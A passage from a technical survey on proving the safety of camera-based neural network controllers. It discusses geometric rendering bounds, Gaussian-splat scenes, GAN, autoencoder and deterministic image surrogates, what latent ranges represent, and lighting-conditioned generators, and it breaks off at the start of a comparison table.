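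These are complete closed-loop proofs, but they start from very small regions. A cubic metre contains a million one-centimetre cubes. Each typically takes 17 minutes to verify for scenes with a few hundred edges, so one computer would need more than 30 years to verify them all. The cubes are small because even slight camera movements can change the image. With this camera, a sideways shift of one centimetre moves a point ten metres away by only 0.07 pixels, but a scene with hundreds of corners is likely to have some very close to a pixel border.

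Invariant regions also help find failures. In seven test cases with few collisions, simulation from random starting points found none in 30 minutes, while a search through invariant regions took between 27 seconds and 12 minutes to find the first. In two scenes where collisions were common, random simulation found more of them than the search did.

Habeeb and colleagues suggest scaling up with interval images, since one interval image can represent many separate images. They later developed such a method for scenes made of triangles. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as computing ranges of colour and depth for each triangle and merging them according to which triangle may be in front. The method allows the camera to move but not to turn.

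### Moving each object separately

If the objects in the scene move as well, one formula for the camera's position is no longer enough. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, treat the image as a stack of layers, one for each object. One of their test systems is Acrobot, an arm with two links. The upper link rotates around a fixed pivot. The lower link also rotates, and its joint travels with the end of the upper one. For each link, the model has a picture, a mask α that marks the pixels it occupies, and a formula that gives its movement from the joint angles. The layers then combine pixel by pixel:

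pixel = α × object + (1 − α) × whatever lies behind it

Estornell and colleagues bound the image with an existing tool, DeepG. For each pixel of each layer, DeepG computes lower and upper limits that depend linearly on the movement, for instance an angle between 40 and 45 degrees. It fits the limits to sampled movements, then adjusts them until they hold over the whole range. Linear bound propagation carries these limits through the layering formula, the controller and the equations of motion to produce a box of possible next states.

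The tests used three standard control tasks: a swinging pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot. The controllers were six-layer networks that received colour images of 25 by 25, 50 by 50 or 100 by 100 pixels. The largest images contain 30,000 numbers, compared with 256 in *NNLander-VeriF*. Bounding an image of this size for one range of states took about 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot, not counting the analysis of the controller.

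Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets over several steps but did not test them against a safety requirement. They measured looseness as the gap between the edge of the computed box and the nearest sampled state. This gap grew with each step, and in Acrobot the bounds on the second arm's angle became especially wide. The bounds also tended to be looser for larger images. Whether resolution caused this is hard to tell, because each image size had its own controller, and the controllers trained on larger images may behave less predictably.

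The layered model suits these exercises because their images are simple drawings of a few rigid shapes. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a scene that divides into separate objects, and that applying the results to real vehicles would need further guarantees.

### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

Building a realistic scene from triangles by hand takes a lot of work. Gaussian splatting, a newer technique, reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft blobs called Gaussians, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. The rendered images can look close to photographs, and explicit formulas still determine them. Li and colleagues developed abstract rendering, a method that bounds the value of every pixel in such an image when the camera moves or turns within a given range or the scene varies.

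Ordinary rendering of a Gaussian scene has four steps, and Li and colleagues bound each of them:

1. The renderer converts each Gaussian to the camera's coordinates. This takes only additions and multiplications, which linear bounds handle well.
2. It projects each Gaussian onto the image, and linear bounds work here too.
3. It calculates how strongly each Gaussian affects a given pixel. The effect fades with distance from the Gaussian's centre, measured relative to its width in that direction, and this requires inverting a matrix that describes its shape. For very thin Gaussians, the usual formula gives extremely wide bounds. Li and colleagues approximate the inverse around a reference point, such as the middle of the range, and add a limit on the approximation error.
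4. It sorts the Gaussians by depth and blends them from front to back, using the same layering rule as above.

Sorting causes trouble when the camera's position is uncertain, because the order may change. If a red, a green and a blue Gaussian could each be in front, a verifier that bounds the colour of the frontmost Gaussian has to allow all three colours at full strength, which makes white. Instead of sorting, Li and colleagues bound whether one Gaussian in each pair hides the other, so each Gaussian keeps its own colour and opacity throughout the calculation.

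The method handles scenes with more than 750,000 Gaussians. It runs 2 to 14 times as fast as the earlier method for triangle scenes, and Li and colleagues report no loss of precision. Thin Gaussians still loosen the bounds, and adjusting their shapes to make the matrices easier to invert was critical in the experiments. If the adjustment changes the picture, the proof applies to the adjusted scene.

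*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, passes the image bounds on to networks that process the images. This could prove, for example, that a classifier gives the right label from every camera position in a given range. In their conference slides, Ji and colleagues present this as an open-loop problem and use classification and pose estimation (working out the camera's position and direction) as the tasks. A closed-loop proof would need a new set of image bounds for every box of states at every step.

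A Gaussian scene also makes the model depend on training data again. The bounds are reliable for the reconstructed scene, but the reconstruction may differ from the place photographed. For example, if the reconstruction is missing a thin cable, the proof covers no images that show the cable.

### What the geometry leaves out

If a geometric model represents the scene and the camera correctly, it covers every image the camera could produce from any position within the stated range. This gives it an advantage in faithfulness over a trained generator, which may miss images from positions between those in its training data.

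Part of the condition concerns the camera itself. In the runway example, a one per cent error in the focal length changes the runway's width in the image as much as a ten-metre change in distance. Allowing the focal length to range from 990 to 1,010 pixels would cover this error, but would widen the range of possible widths from 29.7–30.3 to 29.4–30.6 pixels. Lens distortion, blur and sensor noise would each need a similar allowance. The camera's direction matters even more, because turning it by one degree shifts the centre of the image by about 17 pixels. Habeeb and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the camera's direction, so their drone slides sideways where a real one might turn. They outline an extension to turning vehicles but do not test it.

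Lighting is harder to include. If the brightness of the whole runway scene can vary by 20 per cent either way, the grass lies between 0.56 and 0.84 and the runway between 0.24 and 0.36, so every pixel is uncertain. An interval image bounds each pixel separately, so it would also allow a chequerboard of light and dark grass, which a uniform change in brightness cannot produce. A linear bound with brightness as an extra variable excludes most of these impossible images. The transformations that Estornell and colleagues define include brightness and contrast, although their experiments use only movement. For a shadow, the modeller would also have to describe its position and shape.

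The most serious gaps are objects that nobody thought to include. A model with only the two edges of the runway leaves out the side marking that misled the taxiing controller. An engineer who knew about the marking could add a few more lines to the model, but Chakraborty and Bansal discovered the problem only by searching a detailed simulator that already included the marking.

None of these geometric studies used the taxiing or emergency-braking problem, so their running times do not show whether geometry is faster than a trained generator on the same task. Geometry looks most promising where the scene is small and standardised, such as a runway whose markings follow a published plan. A city street contains too many kinds of objects and surfaces to describe by hand, so a generator trained on camera images is more practical there.

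## Image generators trained on camera data

A generator can learn from recorded images how the view depends on the vehicle's state, so nobody has to describe the scene by hand. Katz and colleagues built their taxiing proof on such a network. Their generator G takes the state s and a short list of latents z and returns an image. In the closed loop, G(s, z) takes the place of the camera image P(s, e):

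next state = f(s, C(G(s, z)))

Because the output of the generator G is the input of the controller C, the two can be joined into one network. The taxiing controller alone has 128 inputs, one per pixel, while the joined network has four inputs (position, heading and two latents), each with a stated range. The image becomes an intermediate layer that the verifier bounds like any other. Tools made for controllers that read a few exact numbers can then complete the verification. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) also uses a recall metric to measure how well the generator can reproduce its training images.

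### How adversarial training works

Training G directly, by penalising the squared difference between each pixel of a generated image and the same pixel of a recorded one, can make it produce images that no camera records. Two recordings from the same position and heading can differ, for instance because a dash of the centreline is in view in only one of them. If the network has no input that separates the two cases, it learns to produce their average, which contains a half-faded dash.

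A generative adversarial network, or GAN, replaces the pixel comparison with a second network, the discriminator D. It receives an image and a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is a real recording from that state. Training adjusts the two networks against each other, and each adjustment lowers the loss of one of them. Katz and colleagues use these losses:

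loss of D = mean of log(1 − D(real image, s)) + mean of log D(G(s, z), s)

loss of G = mean of log(1 − D(G(s, z), s))

Suppose D gives a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The loss of D is log 0.1 + log 0.2 = −3.9, which is better than the −1.4 of a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything. The loss of G is log 0.8 = −0.2. If an adjustment to G raises the score of its images to 0.6, the loss of G falls to log 0.4 = −0.9, and D must detect other differences to improve again. Since D also receives the state, a realistic image of the runway from the wrong position should get a low score. This dependence on the state makes the network a conditional GAN.

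The latents are random numbers, drawn anew for each generated image, and neither loss gives them a meaning. The losses also do not require G to reproduce every real image, so a generator that produces one convincing image per state can score well. Adversarial training often results in a generator that produces only a small part of the real variety, a failure known as mode collapse. A safety proof that relies on such a generator does not cover the images the generator leaves out.

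### The taxiing generator

Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 simulator images from their 200-metre stretch of runway, with positions and headings drawn at random from the whole range that the cells cover. The preprocessing shrinks each image and shifts its pixel values so that they average 0.5. This shift removes any uniform change in brightness.

The two latents mainly account for the distance along the runway, which the two-quantity state leaves out. That distance determines, for example, whether the image shows a dash of the centreline or the gap between two dashes.

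The first generator was convolutional, meaning that it builds the image with small filters that it applies at every position. Its images closely matched the real ones. Most verification tools, however, required plain layers of ReLU neurons, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler replacement with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They chose this size as large enough for realistic images and small enough for the verifier, and they tried two ways of training it:

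- They trained the small network adversarially, against the discriminator that they already had. The result was mode collapse. The network seemed to produce only views between the dashes, so a proof based on it would have missed views in which a dash is prominent.
- They trained the small network to copy the convolutional generator, a procedure called distillation. For the same state and latents, the two networks should return the same pixels, and a good score from the discriminator earned a small bonus. This version reproduced the dashes, and they used it for the proof.

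Before the proof, they simulated the taxiing aircraft from nine starting positions, once with images from the simulator and once with images from the generator. The two sets of paths looked similar, and every path stayed on the runway and ended near the centre.

The proof then covers the states between such test runs. For each of the 16,384 cells, a verifier computes the lowest and highest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latents in their range. It splits the inputs until these limits are accurate to 0.0001. The equations of motion turn the limits into a list of cells that the aircraft may enter next, and a search through these lists gives two guarantees:

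- From any position on the runway, the aircraft stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway lie near its edges and have the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little room to turn.
- From any position on the runway and any heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds. The reachable set then stops changing, so the aircraft remains in that region from then on.

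Both guarantees apply to the surrogate system. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft leaves a 200-metre stretch within 40 seconds, so the claim about what happens "from then on" assumes that the rest of the runway looks like the part in the training images.

### Where the verifier shaped the generator

Several features of this observation model come from the need to keep the analysis manageable, and they affect its faithfulness in different ways.

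The small images are the least harmful simplification, because detail that the preprocessing removes can't influence the controller, so the generator doesn't need to draw it. Cai and colleagues list the reduction of each frame from 216,000 numbers (200 by 360 pixels in colour) to 128 among the simplifications that made verification tractable. Katz and colleagues used small images because the existing controller already took images of this size. A controller that reads full frames would need a much larger generator.

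Distillation has a clearer drawback, because the network in the proof imitates another network that imitates the simulator, and each imitation adds errors. The adversarial variant shows how serious such errors can be, since it missed part of the runway markings but was just as easy to verify as the distilled one. The verifier couldn't have revealed the problem, because a generator that produces less varied images only makes the proof easier. Katz and colleagues found it by looking at the images and measuring their distance from the training data.

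The first verification results drew attention to the artefacts, which also led to the latents' range being cut from ±1 to ±0.8. The cut removed 36 per cent of the square of possible values and tightened the bounds, at the risk of excluding a few real views.

Leaving the distance along the runway out of the state saves the most work. Including it as a third quantity with 128 divisions would have raised the number of cells from 16,384 to about 2.1 million. Because a latent replaces it, the verifier has to allow any view at any step. A dash may appear in every image or in none, although a real aircraft passes dashes and gaps in a fixed order. This only adds behaviour, so it can't make the proof wrong, but it may leave some safe cells unproved.

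### Braking surrogates with very narrow latents

Cai and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, April 2025) used the same approach for emergency braking. Their generator's only inputs are four latents and the distance to the stationary car. Speed is not an input because it does not change the picture in this model.

They built two versions, and distilled neither into a simpler network:

- The grey-scale version has one ordinary layer that turns the five inputs into a coarse grid of numbers, followed by convolutional layers that enlarge the grid into an image. Generator and controller together have eight convolutional layers.
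- The colour version is much deeper and includes self-attention, an operation that lets each part of the image depend on every other part. Its controller has a self-attention layer as well. Together, the two networks have 22 convolutional and two self-attention layers, and the image has 24 times as many values as the taxiing image.

These surrogates are closer to modern vision networks than the taxiing generator, which has four plain layers, but the proof covers a far narrower range of latents, within ±0.01. Cai and colleagues list the latents as standard normal random numbers, which mostly fall between −2 and 2. Such a number falls within ±0.01 about 0.8 per cent of the time, and four independent ones all do so about once in 250 million draws. The reduced range of the taxiing latents, by contrast, still contains 64 per cent of the values drawn in training.

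It is unclear what variation such a narrow range represents. The images change continuously with the latents, so unless the generator is extremely sensitive near zero, it produces almost the same image every time for a given distance. The proof would then cover one typical scene at each distance, with slight, unidentified changes. Cai and colleagues don't report how much the images vary within the range. They could test what the range covers by finding the latents that best reproduce each real image and counting how many of these lie within 0.01 of zero.

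Their conclusion lists larger ranges and more latents as goals that will require better scalability. This suggests that the verifier's capacity limited the range.

### Autoencoders and labelled regions

A variational autoencoder is another kind of trained generator. An encoder compresses an image into a few latents, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the latents close to a simple random distribution, so that nearby latents tend to give similar images. Unlike the adversarial losses, this loss penalises the network for every training image it can't reproduce.

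Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to use such latents in a way that people can interpret. They recorded camera images and steering commands while the CARLA simulator's autopilot drove a car around a track. They reduced the images to 80 by 64 grey pixels that show little besides lane markings, then trained an autoencoder with eight latents on them.

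Each image then becomes a point in an eight-dimensional space, labelled with its steering command. To describe "images that call for a right turn", Parameshwaran and Wang sample points with that label, drop those far from the mean, and take the smallest convex shape around the rest. They enlarge the shape slightly, attach the decoder to the controller, and use α,β-CROWN to check that every point in the shape leads to a right turn.

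Parameshwaran and Wang checked two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, against five requirements of this kind. Both met all five on ordinary images. They then added images with changed brightness or motion blur to the training data and trained a new autoencoder for each range of changes. With brightness between 80 and 120 per cent of the original, NvidiaNet already failed the requirement to keep the steering command between 0.1 and 0.4 on images labelled with that range. ResNet18 met all five requirements up to a range of 60 to 140 per cent and failed two at 50 to 150 per cent. It passed every blur test, while NvidiaNet failed one at the stronger of its two blur levels.

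The percentages describe the training images, whereas the latents of the braking surrogates have no such description. They match the verified shape only approximately, because the shape is built from a finite sample with the outliers removed. An image at 119 per cent brightness may well lie outside it. The shape may also contain images that don't fit its label. A decoder is not linear, so a point halfway between two right-turn points could decode to something other than a right turn, although Parameshwaran and Wang argue that any mixture of right-turn points also decodes to a right-turn image.

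The labels also limit what the check can establish. They specify what the car should do in an image, but not where the car is or what the light is like. In one definition, Parameshwaran and Wang select the images by the controller's own output, so a controller that consistently turned the wrong way would pass. If the labels are the autopilot's commands, the check compares the controller with a presumably competent driver.

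The decoder does not take the vehicle's state as input, so the method checks single decisions but not the car's motion over successive steps. Parameshwaran and Wang leave closed-loop analysis to future work.

### Every latent, but only a sample of starting states

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers the wide latent range that the braking proofs avoid, but gives up certainty that the result holds for every starting state. Its generators are conditional GANs with ten latents, and the analysis lets each latent take any value from −1 to 1, the full range used in training. The method draws individual starting states at random instead of dividing the set of starting states into cells. For each state drawn, it computes a set containing every state the modelled vehicle could reach within K steps.

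If V of N sampled starts turn out safe, a standard statistical bound covers the starts that were not drawn. With confidence 1 − δ,

probability that a random start is safe ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

Ma and colleagues use 2,000 starts and δ = 0.05, which makes the last term about 0.03. If 1,900 starts passed, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 92 per cent of starts are safe. The result is "semi-probabilistic" because it is statistical over the starts and covers the worst case for the latents.

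They also state a condition the generator must meet for the result to apply to the real camera. For each state, every image the camera can deliver must lie within a distance ε of some image the generator can draw for that state. If the verifier then adds a margin of ε around every generated image, the computed sets contain all states the real vehicle can reach. This condition is the coverage requirement with a tolerance, which makes it easier to meet than an exact match.

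To test the assumption, they took real images from a separate test set and searched for the latents that reproduced each one best. They repeated this for generators with 2 to 64 latents, and the average error fell quickly as the number of latents grew. The search may miss the best latents, so the true errors could be smaller. But the assumption is about the worst-case error, and the average can be low even if the generator can't reproduce a few images at all. Nor can a test set show whether the assumption holds in conditions it doesn't contain. The conference paper gives no value of ε for its experiments, so a reader can't compare the margin with the measured errors.

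Ma and colleagues applied the method to four tasks:

- an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane
- a car following a lane in CARLA, on several maps and in varying conditions
- a real model car at one-tenth scale in a miniature city
- a simulated drone avoiding an obstacle

For each simulated task, they collected 20,000 images or state-image pairs. For the model car, they adapted the CARLA generator using only 400 photographs and labelled the car's state in each by hand. This is a rare case of a generator trained partly on images from a physical camera. The taxiing and braking generators were trained on simulator images.

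The images are again small, at 8 by 16 grey pixels for the three driving and taxiing tasks and 64 by 64 for the drone, whose generated images are less precise. For the 8-by-16 images, the generator has the same four layers of 256 neurons as in the taxiing study. In an earlier version of the paper, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that they distilled this generator from a convolutional GAN to reduce the computation needed for verification. They also tried replacing the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, but this led to lower rewards and weaker safety bounds in the taxiing task.

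Ma and colleagues trained controllers to be easy to verify, rather than verifying existing ones. They added a penalty for wide computed bounds to the training loss and trained more on starting states that were hard to prove safe. In all four tasks, these controllers had higher guaranteed probabilities of safety than controllers trained with three earlier safety methods. Verification may therefore work over a wide latent range partly because the controller was trained for it, and a controller designed without verification in mind could get much weaker guarantees.

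A generator can also go wrong at positions outside its training data, where it still returns an image. The taxiing images cover positions up to 10 metres from the centreline, but Ma and colleagues set the safety threshold in this task at 12.5 metres. If a computed set extends beyond 10 metres, the proof relies on extrapolated images.

### What does a box of latents stand for?

The main criticism of these generators is that a range of latents doesn't correspond to any stated range of conditions. The taxiing proof, for example, covers latents from −0.8 to 0.8, but an engineer can't tell from those numbers whether it covers a wet runway or a low sun. Sample images give a rough idea of the conditions covered but don't establish their limits. Retraining the generator from different random weights would probably change what the numbers mean.

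Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that a latent "carries no physical meaning", so its range has to be wide and the verifier must consider far more images than the camera would ever produce. On four simulated control tasks, they compared GANs with two latents against generators that use only the state. The latents made the computed safety margins 1.9 to 69 times less precise.

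That is a real cost, but the comparison favours their side because Geng and colleagues define the camera image as a function of the state alone, which left the latents no variation to represent. In a task with changing light, a generator without latents would still produce only one image for each state, and that image would be partly wrong. The braking surrogates have a tiny latent range, which also contradicts the claim that the range must be wide. The underlying problem is that the latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell whether their range is too wide or too narrow. Researchers notice when a range that is too wide makes proofs fail, but a range that is too narrow can go unnoticed because the proofs succeed.

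Cai and colleagues defend the approach by saying that it allows analysis "beyond just simulations and tests". This is fair for the state variables. Position, heading, distance and speed have units, and a verified cell covers every value between its limits, including those that a test would skip. Nine simulated runs of the taxiing aircraft can't show what happens if it starts ten centimetres to the side. The proof covers that start, but only for the images that the generator produces.

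The analysis can also be useful when a proof fails. Katz and colleagues suggest using it to look for failures, and a state with latents that cause a wrong command would give engineers a specific case to examine. They would still have to confirm the failure in the simulator, because the generated image may be an artefact. A successful proof gives them no specific case to test, so to check it against the real camera, they would need to know which conditions the latents were supposed to cover.

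## How to represent lighting, weather and other variation

An engineer can't tell from a range of unnamed latents which lighting conditions a proof covers. One remedy is to remove the latents, so that the generator produces exactly one image for each state. Another is to keep them but tie each one to a measurable quantity, such as the sun's height above the horizon.

### One image for each state

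Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed the latents in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, which they have since revised and retitled *Action-Guided Reachability*. Their world model, a network that predicts what a system will observe, is a decoder that turns the state into a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels. It is deterministic because the same state always gives the same image.

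In the revised version, the decoder takes two numbers, such as the position of a cart and the angle of the pole balanced on it. Three ordinary layers expand them to 432 numbers in three grids of 12 by 12. Three transposed convolutions then enlarge the grids from 12 cells per side to 24, 48 and 96. Each convolution spreads every number over a 4 by 4 patch of the larger grid and adds the values where patches overlap. A last operation clips the pixels to between 0 and 1. The published layer sizes add up to about 31,000 parameters.

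Training needs no discriminator. For their first version, Geng and colleagues drew 10,000 states at random for each task, recorded the camera image for each, and trained the decoder to minimise the sum of an image loss and a control loss:

loss = mean of w × (generated pixel − real pixel)² + λ × (C(generated image) − C(real image))²

The weight w gives some pixels more influence on the error than others. Suppose a black pole covers one per cent of a white image. A decoder that leaves out the pole has a mean squared error of 0.01. A decoder that draws the pole perfectly but makes the background slightly grey, at 0.9 instead of 1, has almost the same error. With a weight of 10 on the pole's pixels, leaving out the pole produces about ten times as much error as the grey background.

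The first version gives dark pixels the higher weight, because most objects that matter are darker than the background. The revised version uses a saliency map, which shows how much each part of an image matters to the controller. Geng and colleagues find the important parts by occlusion, which means covering parts of an image in turn and measuring how the network's output changes.

The control loss compares the controller C's outputs on the two images. If C would brake at 0.5 on the real image and at 0.2 on the generated one, the decoder is penalised for the squared difference of 0.09, even if the images look alike. The factor λ, set to 0.001 in the first version, balances the two losses. A decoder trained this way is specific to its controller, so a new controller would probably need a new decoder.

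### How much of the improvement comes from removing the latents?

The revised paper compares this decoder with a GAN on four control tasks: the cart and pole, a car climbing a hill, a pendulum, and a small emergency-braking problem. The decoder's squared image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than the GAN's, and its error in the resulting action was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. Its simulated path also stayed 1.2 to 50 times closer to the path under the real camera.

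The bounds improved as well. In the braking task, the car must not hit the obstacle and must stop within 3.5 metres of it. The safety margin is the smaller of the car's shortest distance from the obstacle during the run and 3.5 minus its final distance, so a car that stops 2 metres away has a margin of 1.5. For a box of starting states, the verifier computes an interval that contains the margin of every run, and the requirement holds if the whole interval is above zero. An interval from 1.4 to 1.6 is enough to prove this, but one from −3 to 6 is too wide to show whether the car is safe. The latents made these intervals 1.9 to 69 times as wide.

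An ablation in the first version removes one ingredient at a time to show where the gain in accuracy came from. The table gives a limit on the distance between the modelled path and the real one that should hold for 95 per cent of runs. This distance is the sum of the errors in all the state quantities.

| Generator | Cart and pole | Hill-climbing car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with latents | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
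| Deterministic decoder, image loss only | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Deterministic decoder, both losses | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the GAN, which reduced the limit by a factor of 13 for the cart and pole, 1.9 for the car and 6.6 for the pendulum. Adding the control loss reduced it by a further 9 to 24 per cent.

That change involved the training objective as well as the latents. A GAN learns to produce images that a discriminator accepts, while the decoder learns to match each recorded image directly. Training on a direct comparison of pixels should give a lower pixel error, with or without latents. A cleaner test would be to train the same decoder with the same losses twice, once with latents and once without.

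The width of the GAN's bounds also depends on the latent range. Geng and colleagues used −0.8 to 0.8 in their first closed-loop tests because the taxiing study had used it, but there is no reason why that range should suit a GAN trained on pendulums. In the hill-climbing task, the GAN's reachable sets spread over the entire state space and the verifier could not confirm any cell. A range of ±0.01, like the one in the braking proofs of Cai and colleagues, would have given much tighter sets. This supports the complaint that nobody knows the right range, but it also means that a factor such as 69 partly reflects an arbitrary choice.

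### What a single image leaves out

For these four tasks, removing the latents is the right decision, since each state has exactly one image and latents only loosen the bounds.

On a road, however, a camera can record different images in the same state. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 in sunshine and 0.4 in shadow, and the training data contain both equally often. A decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs the average, 0.6. This is a half-shadow, like the half-faded dash on the runway, and the proof covers neither the sunny image nor the shadowed one. If the controller brakes correctly at 0.6 but fails at 0.4, the verifier can prove the surrogate system safe even though the real car would hit the obstacle whenever the street is in shadow.

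The tight bounds and this gap both come from modelling only one image per state, which leaves the verifier less to bound whether or not the real camera produces only one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large variations in lighting. They measure its fidelity by the average errors in images and actions, which reveal this problem only if the test images include such variation.

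### Giving latents a physical meaning

Ivan Ruchkin's laboratory at the University of Florida, which produced the deterministic decoder, has also argued for keeping latents and giving them physical meaning. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the more common kind of world model, in which an encoder compresses an image into latents, a second network predicts the latents one step later, and a decoder turns the predicted latents into the next image.

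They call such a model physically interpretable if it meets two conditions. There must be a conversion v from the latents z to physical quantities, and predicting and then converting must give the same result as converting and then applying the laws of physics:

v(predicted next z) = physical next state of v(z)

For example, if the latents convert to a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second, the latents predicted for 0.05 seconds later must convert to 29.25 metres. Ordinary training doesn't produce this property, because networks tend to spread each quantity over many latents. Peper and colleagues conclude that proofs based on uninterpretable generators give no guarantee about the physical world.

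Their four principles are ways to get closer to the definition:

- Separate the latents by function, for instance into physical latents and latents for visual style.
- Train each group to respond correctly to known changes. If the scene gets brighter, the physical latents should stay the same and the style latents should change in a predictable way.
- Use every kind of label available, from exact measurements to rough limits.
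- Divide the image into parts and generate each with its own small decoder, so that a verifier can analyse them separately.

Peper and colleagues tested each principle on two simulated tasks, and the last test shows that small decoders may produce less accurate images. Accuracy was measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. On the cart and pole, three small decoders had 28 per cent fewer parameters than one large decoder and scored 0.996, compared with 0.997 for the large one. For a simulated lunar lander, the three decoders had 78 per cent fewer parameters, but SSIM fell from 0.87 to 0.63. The small decoders also received the exact physical state while the large one received learned latents, so partitioning was not the only difference. Peper and colleagues did not run a verifier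 on either version, and they list the gap between a world model and the real world as an open problem.

Physical latents need training data with physical labels, which are often imprecise. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) shows that rough labels can be enough. If distances run from 0 to 60 metres and the labels have a relative width of 10 per cent, the network receives 50 values drawn from a range 6 metres wide instead of the exact distance. The centre of that range may be up to 3 metres from the true distance. Training pulls the physical latents towards the average of these values.

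Known equations of motion then predict how the physical latents change, and training estimates unknown constants such as the mass of the pole. Mao and colleagues recovered these constants with small errors in the cart-and-pole and lunar-lander tasks. They also tested the method on Donkey Car, a small self-driving racing car, but its true constants are unknown.

This gives a meaning to position and speed, which the generators for taxiing and braking already took as inputs. It helps much less with lighting, because everything outside the equations of motion, such as movement in the background, goes into a separate group of visual latents with no assigned meaning. Lighting would go there too, so the problem of choosing a range would remain.

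### The sun as an input

Akinwande and colleagues make lighting a labelled input. Their generator takes the state and a short list of latents, each meant to be a physical quantity with a stated range. The colour version for emergency braking has one latent, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 degrees (at the horizon) to 90 degrees (overhead). The verifier can then bound all the images the generator produces for distances between 30 and 30.6 metres and any sun altitude in this range.

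Because the simulator records the sun's altitude with each frame, the generator can learn by direct comparison, as the deterministic decoder does. Bright and dark images from the same distance no longer conflict as training targets, because their inputs differ. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames in 240 simulated drives through one CARLA town, with a random sun altitude for each drive. Training took about 30 seconds on an H100. The loss combines the average pixel error with 1 − SSIM and doesn't involve the controller.

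The state enters first. One layer turns it into 32 grids of 4 by 4 numbers, and three rounds of transposed convolution enlarge these to eight grids of 32 by 32. Each of these grids, or channels, holds one feature of the scene, such as the edges of the road. Then the latents adjust each channel:

new value = (1 + γ(z)) × old value + β(z)

The factor 1 + γ(z) rescales the channel and β(z) shifts it. Both γ and β are linear functions of the latents z, plus a constant. Suppose z is the sun's altitude, from 0 at the horizon to 1 overhead, with γ(z) = z − 0.5 and β(z) = 0. A feature value of 3 then becomes 1.5 when the sun is at the horizon and 4.5 when it is overhead. A final convolution combines the channels into a colour image, the latents rescale and shift that image once more, and the tanh function maps the result to values between −1 and 1.

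Since γ and β apply to a whole channel, the state controls where things are in the image and the latents mostly control how they look. This suits a general change in brightness or colour. Shadows are harder to represent because they move and change length with the sun. For a fixed state, the two rounds of rescaling make each pixel a quadratic function of the sun's altitude before the tanh. So as the sun climbs, a pixel can go from bright to dark and back, as when one shadow passes over it, but it can't do so twice. Its brightness also can't change abruptly enough to reproduce a sharp shadow edge exactly.

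### Why the generator uses only certain operations

Akinwande and colleagues chose the operations so that a standard verifier can bound each of them. Convolutions are linear, and verifiers have good bounds for ReLU and tanh. The choice is less obvious for normalisation, which keeps a network's values at a convenient scale during training.

The generator uses batch normalisation because it allows tighter bounds than layer normalisation. Batch normalisation divides each channel by a standard deviation that is fixed after training, so the operation is just multiplication by a constant. Layer normalisation computes the standard deviation anew from each input. If a value lies between 1 and 2, dividing it by a fixed standard deviation of 1 leaves this range unchanged. But if the standard deviation can vary between 0.5 and 2, simple bounds on the quotient run from 0.5 to 4.

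The remaining difficulty is multiplying the old value by 1 + γ(z). The old value depends on the state and 1 + γ(z) depends on the sun, and both may vary within a cell. Their product is nonlinear, so linear bound propagation needs linear bounds on it. Akinwande and colleagues use bounds that Garth McCormick published in 1976.

Let a be the factor 1 + γ(z), between 0.5 and 1.5, and let h be the old value, between 2 and 4. Neither a − 0.5 nor h − 2 can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out (a − 0.5)(h − 2) ≥ 0 gives the first limit below, and the other combinations of end points give the rest:

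- a × h ≥ 2a + 0.5h − 1
- a × h ≥ 4a + 1.5h − 6
- a × h ≤ 2a + 1.5h − 3
- a × h ≤ 4a + 0.5h − 2

At the centre of the ranges, where a = 1 and h = 3, the true product is 3 and the limits are 2.5 and 3.5.

Plain intervals would show only that the product lies between 1 and 6. The linear limits help when a later layer uses h again. Suppose it subtracts h from the product to get the change that the light makes to the feature. Plain intervals put the result between 1 − 4 = −3 and 6 − 2 = 4. The first McCormick limit gives a × h − h ≥ 2a − 0.5h − 1, which is never below −2. The third gives a × h − h ≤ 2a + 0.5h − 3, which is never above 2. These limits are exact, since the result is −2 when a = 0.5 and h = 4, and 2 when a = 1.5 and h = 4.

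The largest gap between the product and its nearest bound is the width of a times the width of h, divided by 4, which here is 1 × 2 / 4 = 0.5. Halving the range of the sun's altitude halves the gap. If the altitude is fixed, the gap disappears and the product becomes linear in h. An engineer can therefore tighten the bounds by covering a smaller range of lighting conditions, and can state which conditions were left out.

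### How closely do the images match?

Akinwande and colleagues compared their generators with the GANs for both test problems on simulator frames that they had not used to train their own models. They measured the root mean square error (RMSE) of the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and SSIM. Their generators did better on both measures, usually with far fewer parameters:

| Problem | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
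|---|---|---|---|---|
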